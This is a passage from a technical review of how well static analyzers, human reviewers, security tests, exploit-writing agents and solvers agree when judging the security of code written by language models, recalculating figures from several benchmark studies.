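Both recall figures come from small samples of programs that people read and labeled. Firouzi and Ghafari compared two analyzers with human labels on a larger scale, using 1,080 Python programs from Bruni and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and improving each draft before giving a final answer. Each task targets one weakness (CWE) from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, and the reviewers judged only whether the program had that weakness.

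A doctoral student and a master's student labeled the programs, overseen by a faculty expert. One student labeled all 1,080 programs, and the other independently labeled 108 of them, one per task, so only one person labeled the other 972. The two students' labels had a kappa of 0.94, which corresponds to about three disagreements in 108 programs. It isn't clear whether this kappa is for their labels before or after they discussed their disagreements.

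### Similar totals, different programs

The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep flagged nothing in 60% and CodeQL flagged nothing in 80%. Semgrep's similar total doesn't show that it was nearly as good as a human reviewer, because it and the reviewers could have disagreed about which programs were secure.

Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52, and CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. We can estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives from these figures. About 421 of the 1,080 programs were insecure, and Semgrep caught 54% of them, or about 227. Those 227 made up 52% of its flags, so it flagged about 437 programs, of which about 210 were secure. The same calculation gives the counts for CodeQL.

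| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure and flagged | 227 | 143 |
| Insecure but clean | 194 | 278 |
| Secure but flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Secure and clean | 449 | 589 |
| Verdicts that match the reviewers' | 676 (63%) | 732 (68%) |

Semgrep was wrong about 404 programs, and its score is nearly right only because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms almost cancel out. CodeQL was wrong about fewer programs, 348, but its score is 19 points too high because most of its errors were misses.

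The errors wouldn't cancel out for a model with a different share of insecure programs. Semgrep flagged 54% of the insecure programs and 32% of the secure ones. If those rates held for other models, a model with 40% secure programs would score 55%, and one with 80% secure programs would score 64%. CodeQL would give the same two models 75% and 85%. Either tool would reduce a 40-point difference in security to about nine points.

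Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep matched the reviewers 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%. These figures are inconsistent with the tools' recall and precision, which imply a match rate below 64% for Semgrep and at least 67% for CodeQL, even with the most favorable rounding. The reported figures also reverse the order of the two tools.

Another result in the paper supports the recalculated figure for CodeQL. Both tools flagged the same 30% of the insecure programs, so CodeQL caught at least that many. If it had found no problems in 80% of all programs and agreed with the reviewers on only 61%, it would have caught about 26% of the insecure ones. The recall and precision figures therefore look more reliable than the stated 61%, though only the underlying data could confirm this.

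Both sets of figures are unimpressive. Labeling every program secure would have matched the reviewers on 61% of the programs. Semgrep beats that baseline by about two percentage points in the rebuilt figures and by four in the stated figures. CodeQL beats it by seven points in the rebuilt figures but does not beat it in the stated ones.

A clean result was some evidence that a program was secure. Of the programs that Semgrep did not flag, 30% were insecure, as were 32% of those that CodeQL did not flag, compared with 39% of all the programs.

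Bruni and colleagues counted a program as insecure only if both tools flagged it, and the paper's figures allow a check on this rule. Both tools flagged about 126 insecure programs and 40 secure ones, so the rule would give a security score of 85%, well above the reviewers' 61%. If a flag from either tool were enough, the score would be 55%. CodeQL would contribute little to that result, because it flagged only about 17 insecure programs that Semgrep missed. Requiring both flags matches the reviewers most often, on 69% of programs, but it misses 70% of the insecure ones.

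The 1,080 programs provide less evidence than 1,080 unrelated ones would, because answers to the same task tend to resemble one another, and a rule that mishandles one common solution may be wrong up to ten times. The reviewers' labels also cover only the target weakness, so a program they called secure may have had a different flaw. Both tools often reported other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those reports were right.

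### Allowing for chance

Two judges who label programs at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of programs on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which we would expect them to agree by chance, given how often each of them says "insecure". Semgrep flagged 40.5% of the programs, and the reviewers labeled 39% insecure. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "insecure" for 15.8% of programs (0.405 × 0.39) and "secure" for 36.3% (0.595 × 0.61). They would agree on 52.1% in total. The actual figure is 62.6%, so

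κ = (0.626 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.521) = 0.22

For CodeQL, chance agreement is 56.7% and kappa is 0.26. The agreement rates that Firouzi and Ghafari state would give kappas of 0.27 for Semgrep and 0.10 for CodeQL. Calling every program secure matches the reviewers 61% of the time but gives a kappa of 0.

Kappa is also useful for the manual check by Dai and colleagues, in which five judges gave the same Mistral-written programs security scores ranging from 0% to 95%. Half of those programs were insecure, so chance agreement is 50% for every judge. Kappa is 0.14 for Bearer, 0.10 for CodeQL and 0.05 for Bandit, and for the two language models it is 0.10 (Qwen2.5-72B) and 0 (Llama 3.3 70B). With so few programs, the 95% margin of error on each kappa is about ±0.3, so none of the five did detectably better than chance. Dai and colleagues report sampling 44 programs, but each row of their results adds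 up to 42. Two more programs would hardly change these figures.

CodeQL and Qwen2.5-72B have the same kappa, although all of CodeQL's mistakes were misses and all but one of Qwen's were false alarms. In one case, Qwen reported that a program leaked sensitive information into its logs, but the program didn't write any logs. Dai and colleagues left both language models out of their later scoring because of such false alarms.

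Neither model had special training for the job. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* recommends a language model trained as a judge. It reports that this judge, a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters, beat both static tools by a wide margin on 142 Python samples that models had written and people had labeled. The poor results of the two untrained judges therefore don't rule out language models in general.

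### Where CodeQL and reviewers mostly agreed

Sun and colleagues inspected 40 programs from their model-editing experiments and disagreed with CodeQL about only three. CodeQL had flagged 20 of the programs and not the other 20. One flag was wrong and two of the unflagged programs were insecure, which gives a precision of 95%, a recall of 90.5% and a kappa of 0.85.

The false alarm concerned a C program that writes a number between 0 and 1, with two decimal places, into a 100-character buffer. The function it uses can write past the end of a buffer, but this number needs only four characters. In one of the misses, a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded.

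CodeQL probably did so much better here because the test suited it. Sun and colleagues discarded programs that didn't compile and looked only for specific weaknesses, using rules fitted to these tasks. The prompts also give CodeQL much of the context that short snippets often lack. The original benchmark's creators had found one false positive and one false negative in the rules and reported both to the CodeQL team, which fixed them. This is a reasonable way to build an oracle. The result shows that CodeQL can agree closely with people on tasks for which someone has adjusted and checked the rules, but it doesn't show how well the default rules would do on new tasks.

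The balanced sample also overstates recall in the experiments. The six unedited models had an average security score of about 71% on the tasks for nine weaknesses, so clean programs were much more common in the experiments than in the sample. If 95% of flagged programs and 10% of clean ones are insecure, as in the sample, recall at that score is about 80%. The 10% comes from only two programs in 20, so its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%, which would put recall between 55% and 97%.

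*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), which compares ways of retraining models to write safer code, also found close agreement between automated verdicts and people. Three security experts labeled 300 randomly selected snippets. The study reports a false positive rate of 3.5% and a false negative rate of 2.0% for the automated verdicts. Agreement was 94.2% for injection, 81.6% for authentication and 78.1% for path traversal, in which outside input can make a program open the wrong file. The study attributes the high figure for injection to the clear patterns that such flaws leave in the code.

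These figures are inconsistent. Overall agreement would be at least 94.5% whether the two error rates are shares of all snippets or of the secure and insecure ones separately, but that is higher than the figure for any type of weakness. The figures by type may describe something else, such as agreement among the experts. The study is still evidence in favor of automated verdicts, but its error rates are hard to compare with those of other studies.

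### Reviews of code from newer models

When static analyzers flag nothing in a whole category of weakness, an evaluator can't tell whether the models avoid the weakness or the tools miss it. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) used Bandit and Semgrep to check Python programs from six models, most of them released in 2025, including Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 3. The programs covered nine types of weakness, and the tools reported nothing on the tasks for six of them. The two researchers independently labeled 15 programs from each of those six categories, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

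| Target weakness | Insecure programs out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 14 |
| Weak cryptography | 7 |
| Weak random numbers | 2 |
| SQL injection | 1 |
| Missing certificate checks | 0 |
| Passwords written into the code | 0 |

The absence of flags correctly indicated safe code for certificates and passwords, but nearly every unflagged program was insecure for cross-site scripting. An evaluator who relied on these two tools would conclude that the models had solved cross-site scripting, whereas Veracode's analyzer fails models on more than 80% of its own tasks for that vulnerability.

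In total, 24 of the 90 clean programs (26.7%) were insecure, close to the 30% and 32% in Firouzi and Ghafari's data. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call the 26.7% the tools' false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of insecure programs that a tool misses, which is 100% in this sample.

*SecDrift* mainly tested whether mentioning an industry, such as nuclear power, makes models write less secure code. The tools missed flaws in 8 of 29 programs from the basic prompts, 10 of 29 from prompts with industry terms, and 6 of 32 from prompts that described an industry setting in full. This somewhat supports the argument that analyzers miss flaws in similar shares of programs under different prompts, but the samples are too small to conclude much.

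In the master's thesis *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) examined longer programs from newer models. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote 25 backends (the server side of a web application) for tasks such as login, payments and file uploads. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 61 of the 75 backends. Khan then reviewed the findings by hand and rejected about a third of them. The original totals below are calculated from Khan's percentages.

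| Model | Findings before review | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 14 (37.8%) | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 19 (47.5%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85 | 22 (25.9%) | 63 |

GPT-5.2 had the fewest findings before the review, and Gemini had the fewest after it. The difference between the two is small, but the switch shows that false positives can change a ranking when they are more common for one model than another. Many of the rejected findings concerned code that was harmless in context. For example, Bandit reported weak cryptography in some backends that used ordinary random numbers to simulate payments.

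Khan also audited 30 of the backends by reading the code and attacking the running programs. For each of the five tasks, Khan chose the three backends with the fewest confirmed findings from automated tools and the three with the most. The audit found flaws in 22 of the 30, including some with no automated findings. Several programs by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, for example, let new users choose their own role when they registered, so anyone could become an administrator. The code checked that the role was valid, but not whether the user was entitled to it.

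The scanners and the audit mostly found different kinds of problems. Most accepted scanner findings were passwords in the code and unsafe settings, while the audit found many access control failures. Because Khan chose extreme cases, the 22 in 30 figure is not an estimate of how many of all 75 backends were insecure.

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), an expert checked only the flagged code in a random sample of generated projects and found a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. These figures are well above the 67% and 52% in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, likely because the expert could accept a flag for any weakness, not just the one the task targeted. The paper's conclusion that its vulnerability rates are conservative doesn't follow from these figures. False positives raise the rates, and only a check of unflagged code could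 show whether missed vulnerabilities lower them by more.

### How far reviewers agree with each other

All of these comparisons treat human labels as correct. Lunghi and colleagues tested how consistently humans label code written for *RiskyPy* (2026), the benchmark whose tasks tend to produce flagged programs. Two software engineering experts, with seven and eight years of experience, independently labeled the same 50 programs. They had to call a program secure if it contained no vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task. They agreed on 33 of the 50 programs, for a kappa of 0.36. The full set of outcomes can be calculated from the published totals.

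| | Expert B: secure | Expert B: insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: secure | 15 | 15 |
| Expert A: insecure | 2 | 18 |

The experts differed mainly in strictness. Expert A called 60% of the programs secure, and Expert B called 34% secure. Researchers who had hired only one of them for a benchmark would have reported that expert's figure as the true security score.

We can also score one expert as if they were an analyzer. If we take Expert B's labels as the truth, Expert A was right about 18 of the 20 programs they flagged, a precision of 90%. Expert B found 33 insecure programs, so Expert A's recall was 55%, about the same as Semgrep's in the GPT-4o study. With the roles reversed, Expert B's precision was 55% and their recall was 90%. So a competent judge can have a recall of 55% because they apply a different standard of what counts as insecure. The similar recall doesn't make Semgrep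 as good as an expert, because the programs and the question differed from those in the GPT-4o study.

Much of the difference between this kappa of 0.36 and the 0.94 in Firouzi and Ghafari's study comes from the question reviewers were asked. A reviewer checking whether `find_order` allows SQL injection has to follow one value to one database command. Checking the function for any exploitable flaw also requires deciding which weaknesses to consider, who can call the function, and whether other parts of the application provide protection, and two careful reviewers may make different assumptions about each.

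Reviewers who nearly always agree about a single type of weakness can often disagree about a whole program, because small differences add up. To use invented numbers, suppose that two reviewers consider 20 types of weakness separately and disagree about 2% of programs for each type. If the disagreements are unrelated, the reviewers will disagree about at least one type in 33% of programs (1 − 0.98²⁰). Their overall verdicts will differ somewhat less often, because both may have found another flaw in the same program.

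In some recent work, reviewers answered even more specific questions. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write rules for analyzers, three people judged whether each of 100 CodeQL warnings was a false positive, and all three agreed on 90. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students judged whether each of 50 findings matched a known vulnerability, and they agreed on all 50. The table compares the questions. For three reviewers, the figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

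| Question | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does this finding match a known vulnerability? | 50 findings | Full agreement |
| Does this program have the weakness its task targets? | 108 GPT-4o programs | 0.94 |
| Is this CodeQL warning a false positive? | 100 warnings | 0.84 |
| Is this snippet secure, judged by a fixed list of criteria? | 300 snippets | 0.79 |
| Does this clean program have the weakness its task targets? | 90 programs in *SecDrift* | 0.62 |
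| Does this program have any exploitable vulnerability? | 50 RiskyPy programs | 0.36 |

Reviewers sometimes disagree even when asked a narrow question. Those in *SecDrift* also looked for one weakness at a time, but they initially disagreed about 15 of the 90 programs, mostly those involving weak cryptography or cross-site scripting. Some programs, for instance, stored passwords with a hash function that was otherwise sound but fast enough to help an attacker guess passwords, and whether that counts as weak cryptography is a matter of judgment. Conversely, the three experts who labeled 300 snippets answered a broad question fairly consistently, perhaps because they worked from written criteria for matters such as input validation and error handling. Kappa also depends on how common insecure programs are in a sample, so small differences between rows mean little.

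Disagreement between reviewers limits how precisely anyone can state an analyzer's accuracy. An analyzer's rates of agreement with two reviewers can differ by as much as the share of programs on which the reviewers disagree. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers disagreed on about 3% of programs, so the choice of reviewer could change the measured agreement by only about three points. The RiskyPy experts disagreed on 34%, so an analyzer that matched one of them on 70% of the programs could match the other on anywhere from 36% to 96%. An analyzer that flagged every program would be right 40% of the time according to Expert A and 66% according to Expert B.

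Lunghi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1, to label the rest of the RiskyPy programs. Its labels matched the two experts' on 74% and 72% of the 50 programs, more often than the experts' labels matched each other. Where the experts agreed, the model gave the same label 85% of the time. Where they disagreed, its label matched one expert's nine times and the other's eight times. Lunghi and colleagues conclude correctly that the model's labels fall within the range of human disagreement, but that range is wide. The analyzers' precision of 47.6% on DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs depends on the model's labels, and it would probably be higher if Expert B had labeled the programs and lower if Expert A had.

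## Agreement with security tests and working exploits

Reviewers often disagree because they make different guesses about what a hostile user could do to a program. An evaluator can settle some of these disagreements by running the program and attacking it. The test oracle then checks for a consequence, such as altered data, a visitor gaining access to a restricted file, or a write outside the program's own memory, so the way the code is written doesn't directly affect the verdict.

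### How these oracles work

A security test runs the model's code with chosen input and checks what happens. CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each task has functional tests, which check that ordinary inputs produce the right outputs, and security tests, which check whatever the weakness would affect. A test for SQL injection checks that the data is still intact, and a test for denial of service fails code that exceeds a time limit.

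For `find_order`, such a test could send a hostile order number and check the database for changes. The original version would fail, and the version that supplies the number as a parameter would pass. A version that rejects anything except digits would also pass, although the CodeQL tutorial's query wrongly flags it.

A test can be wrong too, so Peng and colleagues wrote at least two reference solutions for every task. Secure solutions must pass all the tests, and insecure ones must pass the functional tests but fail a security test. This confirms that a programmer can avoid the weakness without losing functionality, and that the tests catch at least one form of it, though they may miss others. GPT-4o passed the functional tests 80.8% of the time and both sets 50.2% of the time, so about 38% of its working answers failed a security test.

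Eleven of the tasks concern memory errors in C. A program that writes past the end of an array may appear to work if nothing else is using that memory. To detect out-of-bounds access, Peng and colleagues therefore compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which adds a check to each memory access and reports any that falls outside the permitted area. Sanitizers rarely give false alarms, but they only check code that runs during the tests.

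*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests security by attacking complete web applications. It has 28 scenarios, such as a forum and a service that stores credit card numbers. Models write each one in 14 web frameworks across six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The evaluator starts the application in an isolated container, runs functional tests, and then attacks it through the same web interface that visitors would use. Some attacks only send requests, for example to read files outside the permitted folder. Others also inspect what the application has stored, such as badly protected passwords in its database. Since the attacks don't depend on the source code, the same ones can be used on every framework.

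Security experts wrote the BaxBench attacks and refined them on sample applications written by people and by GPT-4o. They used a static analyzer, Snyk Code, to help find ideas for attacks, so their choice isn't wholly independent of static analysis. However, an attack counts only if it succeeds. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result in the original study, with 35% of its applications both working and resisting every attack. For the average model, attacks succeeded against about half of the working applications.

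A solver takes a mathematical description of some code and a safety condition, such as "this index stays within the array", and searches for input values that break the condition. Unlike a test, which tries a few inputs, a solver can cover every input that the description allows. Its result depends on the accuracy of the description, which may leave out limits that the real program places on its input.

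Vero and colleagues call their results an upper bound on security, because an application that survives every attack may still have a flaw that none of the attacks target. A successful attack proves that an application is insecure, though this proof is weaker for resource exhaustion, because someone has to decide how much memory or time is too much.

### Flags compared with consequences

Lunghi and colleagues compared flags from Semgrep and Bandit with the oracles of three Python benchmarks. They counted only working programs, so models got no credit for broken code. They used the 84 single-file Python tasks from BaxBench.

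The second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, comes from *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). It has 140 tasks, ten for each of 14 types of weakness, with an average of almost five security tests per task. The third is a 73-task version of RiskyPy, in which a language model, GPT-5.1, decides whether each program works and whether it is secure.

The table gives results for programs the models wrote without analyzer feedback. The last column is calculated from the published percentages. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B combine three runs.

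| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Insecure among flagged (precision) | Insecure among clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
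| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 68.0% | 57.1% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 46.2% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 27.3% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 81.0% | 61.2% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the three models would get security scores between 94% and 97% if judged by the analyzers, but their true scores are between 13% and 38% according to the security tests.

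Recall ranges from 4.2% on SecEvalPlus to 93.8% on RiskyPy, but in every row it is within five points of the share of programs flagged, about what random flagging would produce. The high recall on RiskyPy is therefore hardly better evidence than the low recall on SecEvalPlus that the analyzers can distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones.

A clean result is most informative on RiskyPy, where 42% of clean programs from the three models combined were insecure, compared with 54% of flagged ones. Even this difference is weak evidence, because the programs are repeated answers to the same 73 tasks. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's clean applications were slightly more likely to be exploitable than its flagged ones. SecEvalPlus had too few flags for a comparison.

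### Why the choice of benchmark decides the answer

With the same analyzers and the same DeepSeek model, static analysis can catch 94% of insecure programs on one benchmark and 4% on another. Much of the difference comes from how the benchmarks' designers chose their tasks and defined "insecure".

*RiskyPy* describes an automated process for creating tasks that favors code the analyzers can flag. It starts with 12 risky areas of programming, such as running shell commands and reading XML files, and combines up to three at a time into 298 candidate tasks. It keeps a task only if a small model can solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flags a solution by GPT-4o-mini. If neither tool flags anything, another model rewrites the task to encourage riskier choices without mentioning security.

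The flag requirement eliminated only 12 of the 298 candidates. The choice of areas probably contributed more to the high flag rate, since analyzers have well-known rules for shell commands, XML parsers and similar features. Missing authorization was one of the weaknesses the designers had in mind, but the analyzers never reported it, for the reasons given in the section on rule coverage.

RiskyPy's oracle is also the least well grounded of the three, because nobody attacks the programs. Even whether a program works is a matter of judgment. When three experienced Python programmers checked the same 30 programs, one rejected 3 and another rejected 24. The model that judges functionality agreed with the majority verdict on 26 of the 29 programs that had one.

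In SecEvalPlus, unlike in RiskyPy, many of the weaknesses have no pattern in the code that a rule could match, and the tests are strict. Wang and colleagues require a program to reject invalid or hostile input by raising an error of an accepted type. They argue that explicit rejection is a safe default and is easy to test for definitively. But a program that handles hostile input harmlessly without raising such an error still fails.

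One task asks for a function that lists the files in a directory, and the target weakness is command injection. Python's built-in `os.listdir` doesn't use a shell, so it isn't open to command injection. But a solution that simply called it would fail the task's test suite, because the suite requires a `ValueError` for an empty directory name and `os.listdir` raises a `FileNotFoundError`. If tests like this count toward the security result, some of the 62% to 87% of working programs classed as insecure lack an input check but have no exploitable weakness, and analyzer rules for command injection should not flag them.

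This makes the analyzers' recall on SecEvalPlus look lower than it would against working exploits, though it's unclear by how much. The tests do include hostile inputs, and every insecure reference solution fails at least one security test. Wang and colleagues' full benchmark, which includes SecEvalPlus, is also hard for better models. GPT-5 passed all the tests on only 22.4% of its 255 tasks.

BaxBench has the most realistic oracle of the three, but the analyzers' most frequent flag there comes from the Semgrep rule against accepting outside connections, which every working application must do. The analyzers flagged only 34.3% of DeepSeek's working applications at all, so the rule evidently matches only some ways of starting a server. Many flags therefore depend on how a model wrote one line, which has little to do with whether the attacks succeed.

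Removing that rule might improve precision, but recall would either fall or stay the same, and it was already only 32.4% for DeepSeek.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Measuring attacks across all applications can make a model look safer than it is, because an application that doesn't start can't be attacked. In Lunghi and colleagues' BaxBench runs, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks, at 26%, compared with 32% for DeepSeek and 33% for Qwen2.5-72B. But only 12 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's 84 applications worked, and attacks succeeded against 8 of those 12. Among working applications, DeepSeek had the lowest rate, at 41%.

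The same problem affects the methods in the next section, which use an analyzer's flags to guide a model, because a model that follows the rule about outside connections can make its server unreachable.

Security tests may also fail to finish. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), which tests whether giving models a set of security requirements improves their code, reports these cases separately. In a baseline run on 28 BaxBench scenarios, 5 applications had no complete security result, and attacks succeeded against 39% of the rest. In a run with a coding agent that received the requirements, 10 had no complete result, and attacks succeeded against 17% of the rest. Counting the unfinished cases as secure would lower these rates to 32% and 11%. The two runs also used different frameworks, so the difference in their rates doesn't measure the effect of the requirements.

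An application that works and survives all of the experts' attacks may still be vulnerable to one they didn't write. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to write new scenarios, functional tests and attacks. It accepts an attack only if the attack succeeds against a vulnerable version of an application and fails against a repaired one. On BaxBench's own scenarios, the generated attacks lowered the benchmark's upper bound on security, so the experts' attacks had missed some insecure applications.

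Some of the flags that Lunghi and colleagues counted as false positives on BaxBench may therefore point to real flaws. But stronger attacks would also find flaws in applications that the analyzers did not flag. The analyzers would look better only if the newly found flaws were more common in flagged applications than in unflagged ones.

### Attacking programs that passed two analyzers

Pourleyli and colleagues looked for working exploits in code that Bandit and Semgrep had not flagged. They started with 1,355 Python files: 121 from SecurityEval (security-related programming tasks), 810 from RedCode (risky programs for testing AI agents), and 424 from CyberNative (vulnerable code written by language models). The two analyzers flagged 701 files and reported nothing on the other 654.

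An agent built on gpt-5.4-nano then read each clean file five times and kept any suspected weakness that it reported at least three times. This produced 394 candidates in 235 files. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote attacks and ran them in a container without network access. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts produced evidence of a successful attack.

| Outcome | Suspected weaknesses | Share |
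|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 30.5% |
| Partly confirmed | 20 | 5.1% |
| Not triggered | 208 | 52.8% |
| Inconclusive | 46 | 11.7% |

The 120 confirmed weaknesses were in 83 files, 12.7% of the clean files. The two agents used 96.3 million tokens and took 28.7 hours, including the time spent finding candidates.

The 12.7% can't be read as the share of clean files that are exploitable. The second agent attacked only what the first had suspected, and some attacks may have failed because the container lacked a network or an outside service, so a "not triggered" result doesn't show that a suspicion was wrong. These limits make the figure too low, but the agents, whose verdicts no person checked, may also have confirmed weaknesses that don't matter, which would make it too high.

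The clearest example is predictable random numbers (CWE-330 and CWE-338), where the agents suspected 29 weaknesses and confirmed all 29. To confirm one, an agent often only had to show that the program used an ordinary random number generator rather than a cryptographic one. The first agent had already noticed this, and it doesn't show that an attacker would gain anything by predicting the numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model to find and confirm weaknesses may let it confirm its own mistakes.

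Other types were harder to confirm. The agent confirmed 27 of 49 suspected cases of resource exhaustion and 7 of 35 suspected cases of path traversal. It confirmed none of the suspected cases of code injection or unrestricted file upload.

The paper notes that neither analyzer reported CWE-338 or CWE-916 (weak password hashing) anywhere in the collection, and concludes that whole categories fall outside their coverage. That may not hold for CWE-338, which is a narrower form of CWE-330. Bandit reported CWE-330 in other files, so it probably has a rule for the problem under that number, though it still missed the problem in these files.

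Most of the evidence is also not about AI-written answers to ordinary requests. Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 106 came from RedCode, 12 from the files written by language models, which were meant to be vulnerable, and 2 from SecurityEval, the collection closest to a normal coding benchmark.

The researchers didn't attack the 701 flagged files, so we can't tell from the study whether clean files were safer than flagged ones. The study does show that a clean result from two analyzers doesn't rule out a working exploit. At the same rate, attacking the clean programs among the roughly 40,000 that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote in Bruni and colleagues' experiment would take about five weeks of running time, if about half of them were clean.

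### Weaknesses found by a solver

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a much wider gap between analyzers and their own oracle. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 programming tasks each and checked the 3,500 answers with COBALT. It reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

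COBALT first uses text and syntax rules to find suspicious places. For some of them, it then asks a solver, Z3, whether any input could cause a fault. A typical example is a C program that reserves memory for *n* whole numbers:

`int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));`

Each number takes 4 bytes. If the computer stores the product in 32 bits, it drops any multiple of 2³², so a very large *n* can produce a small result. The solver looks for an *n* such that

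4*n* mod 2³² < *n*

One answer is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. Then 4*n* is 2³² + 4, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 2³². The program reserves room for only one number but may write more than a billion. Blain and Noiseux classify the 1,055 findings that have such an answer as "formally proven".

The proof covers only the arithmetic. The formula lets *n* take any 32-bit value, but the overflow can't happen if the code that calls this function never asks for more than 1,000 numbers. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, whereas on an ordinary 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication with 64 bits, so the same *n* would request about 4.3 gigabytes instead of 4 bytes. The missing check is still poor practice and could be dangerous on smaller devices, but the solver's answer alone doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the program.

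The researchers selected seven findings and wrote a demonstration for each to test whether they hold up in practice. Six succeeded. The paper's introduction describes all six as memory corruption, but its results table lists only four memory faults. The other two are an SQL injection and a weak password hash, from which the researchers recovered a six-letter password. In the seventh case, Python blocked the attack. The demonstrations show that some findings are real, but seven hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how many of the 1,055 are.

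The comparison with other analyzers used an earlier, smaller set of 250 programs from five models. COBALT had reported 162 findings in that set, 90 of them with a solver's answer. Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL and three analyzers for C (Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer and FlawFinder) together caught 2 of the 90. Semgrep caught both by flagging `strcat`, a risky C function that also appeared in those programs, rather than by detecting the overflow. The paper's claim that the tools miss 97.8% of proven vulnerabilities is based on these 90 findings, so it doesn't apply to the 1,055.

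The other headline figure, that six tools combined flagged only 7.6% of programs, comes from Semgrep and Bandit alone. The three C analyzers ran only on the 87 C programs, and CodeQL ran only on the 90 programs with proven findings.

It is plausible that these tools don't flag the multiplication, since a rule that did would also flag a lot of harmless code. CodeQL's overflow rules generally need evidence that an attacker controls the number, which a short program may not contain. Whether CodeQL should flag the multiplication depends on how large *n* can actually get, which COBALT doesn't establish. Also, 22 of the 90 findings are in Python, whose ordinary integers don't overflow. The paper gives a formula only for integer overflow, so readers can't tell what the solver proved in the Python cases.

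Blain and Noiseux also asked the models to review their own programs with proven findings, and the models called 70 of 89 vulnerable. The researchers conclude that models know about these weaknesses but don't apply that knowledge when they write code. That conclusion needs a control, because the study didn't have the models review secure programs. Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, as Qwen2.5-72B did in Dai and colleagues' check.

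The founders of Cobalt AI wrote the study, and they use the comparison to argue that solvers should be mandatory when reviewing AI-written code. The study is good evidence that common analyzers rarely report unchecked arithmetic in memory allocation. It doesn't measure their recall, because nobody has established how many of COBALT's findings an attacker could exploit.

### When the methods rank AI and human code differently

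The oracles can also disagree with one another. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the other 1,695. The researchers checked the programs with static analyzers, with sanitizers during the tasks' public tests, and with ESBMC, a tool that uses a solver to look for inputs that cause errors.

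The table gives the share of programs that each method flagged. An odds ratio above 1 means that the method was more likely to flag AI-written code than human code, after adjusting for several programs answering the same task.

| Method | AI-written | Human-written | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck (static analyzer) | 38.3% | 45.1% | 0.68 (0.57–0.81) |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 (1.52–3.03) |
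| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 (0.61–0.92) |

AI-written code looks worse when tested with the sanitizers but better when checked with the solver or the static analyzer, Cppcheck. The odds ratio for Cppcheck is adjusted for program length, because longer programs get more warnings, and the one for the sanitizers is adjusted for the share of tests passed. Most of Cppcheck's warnings concerned code quality, so its result is weak evidence about security.

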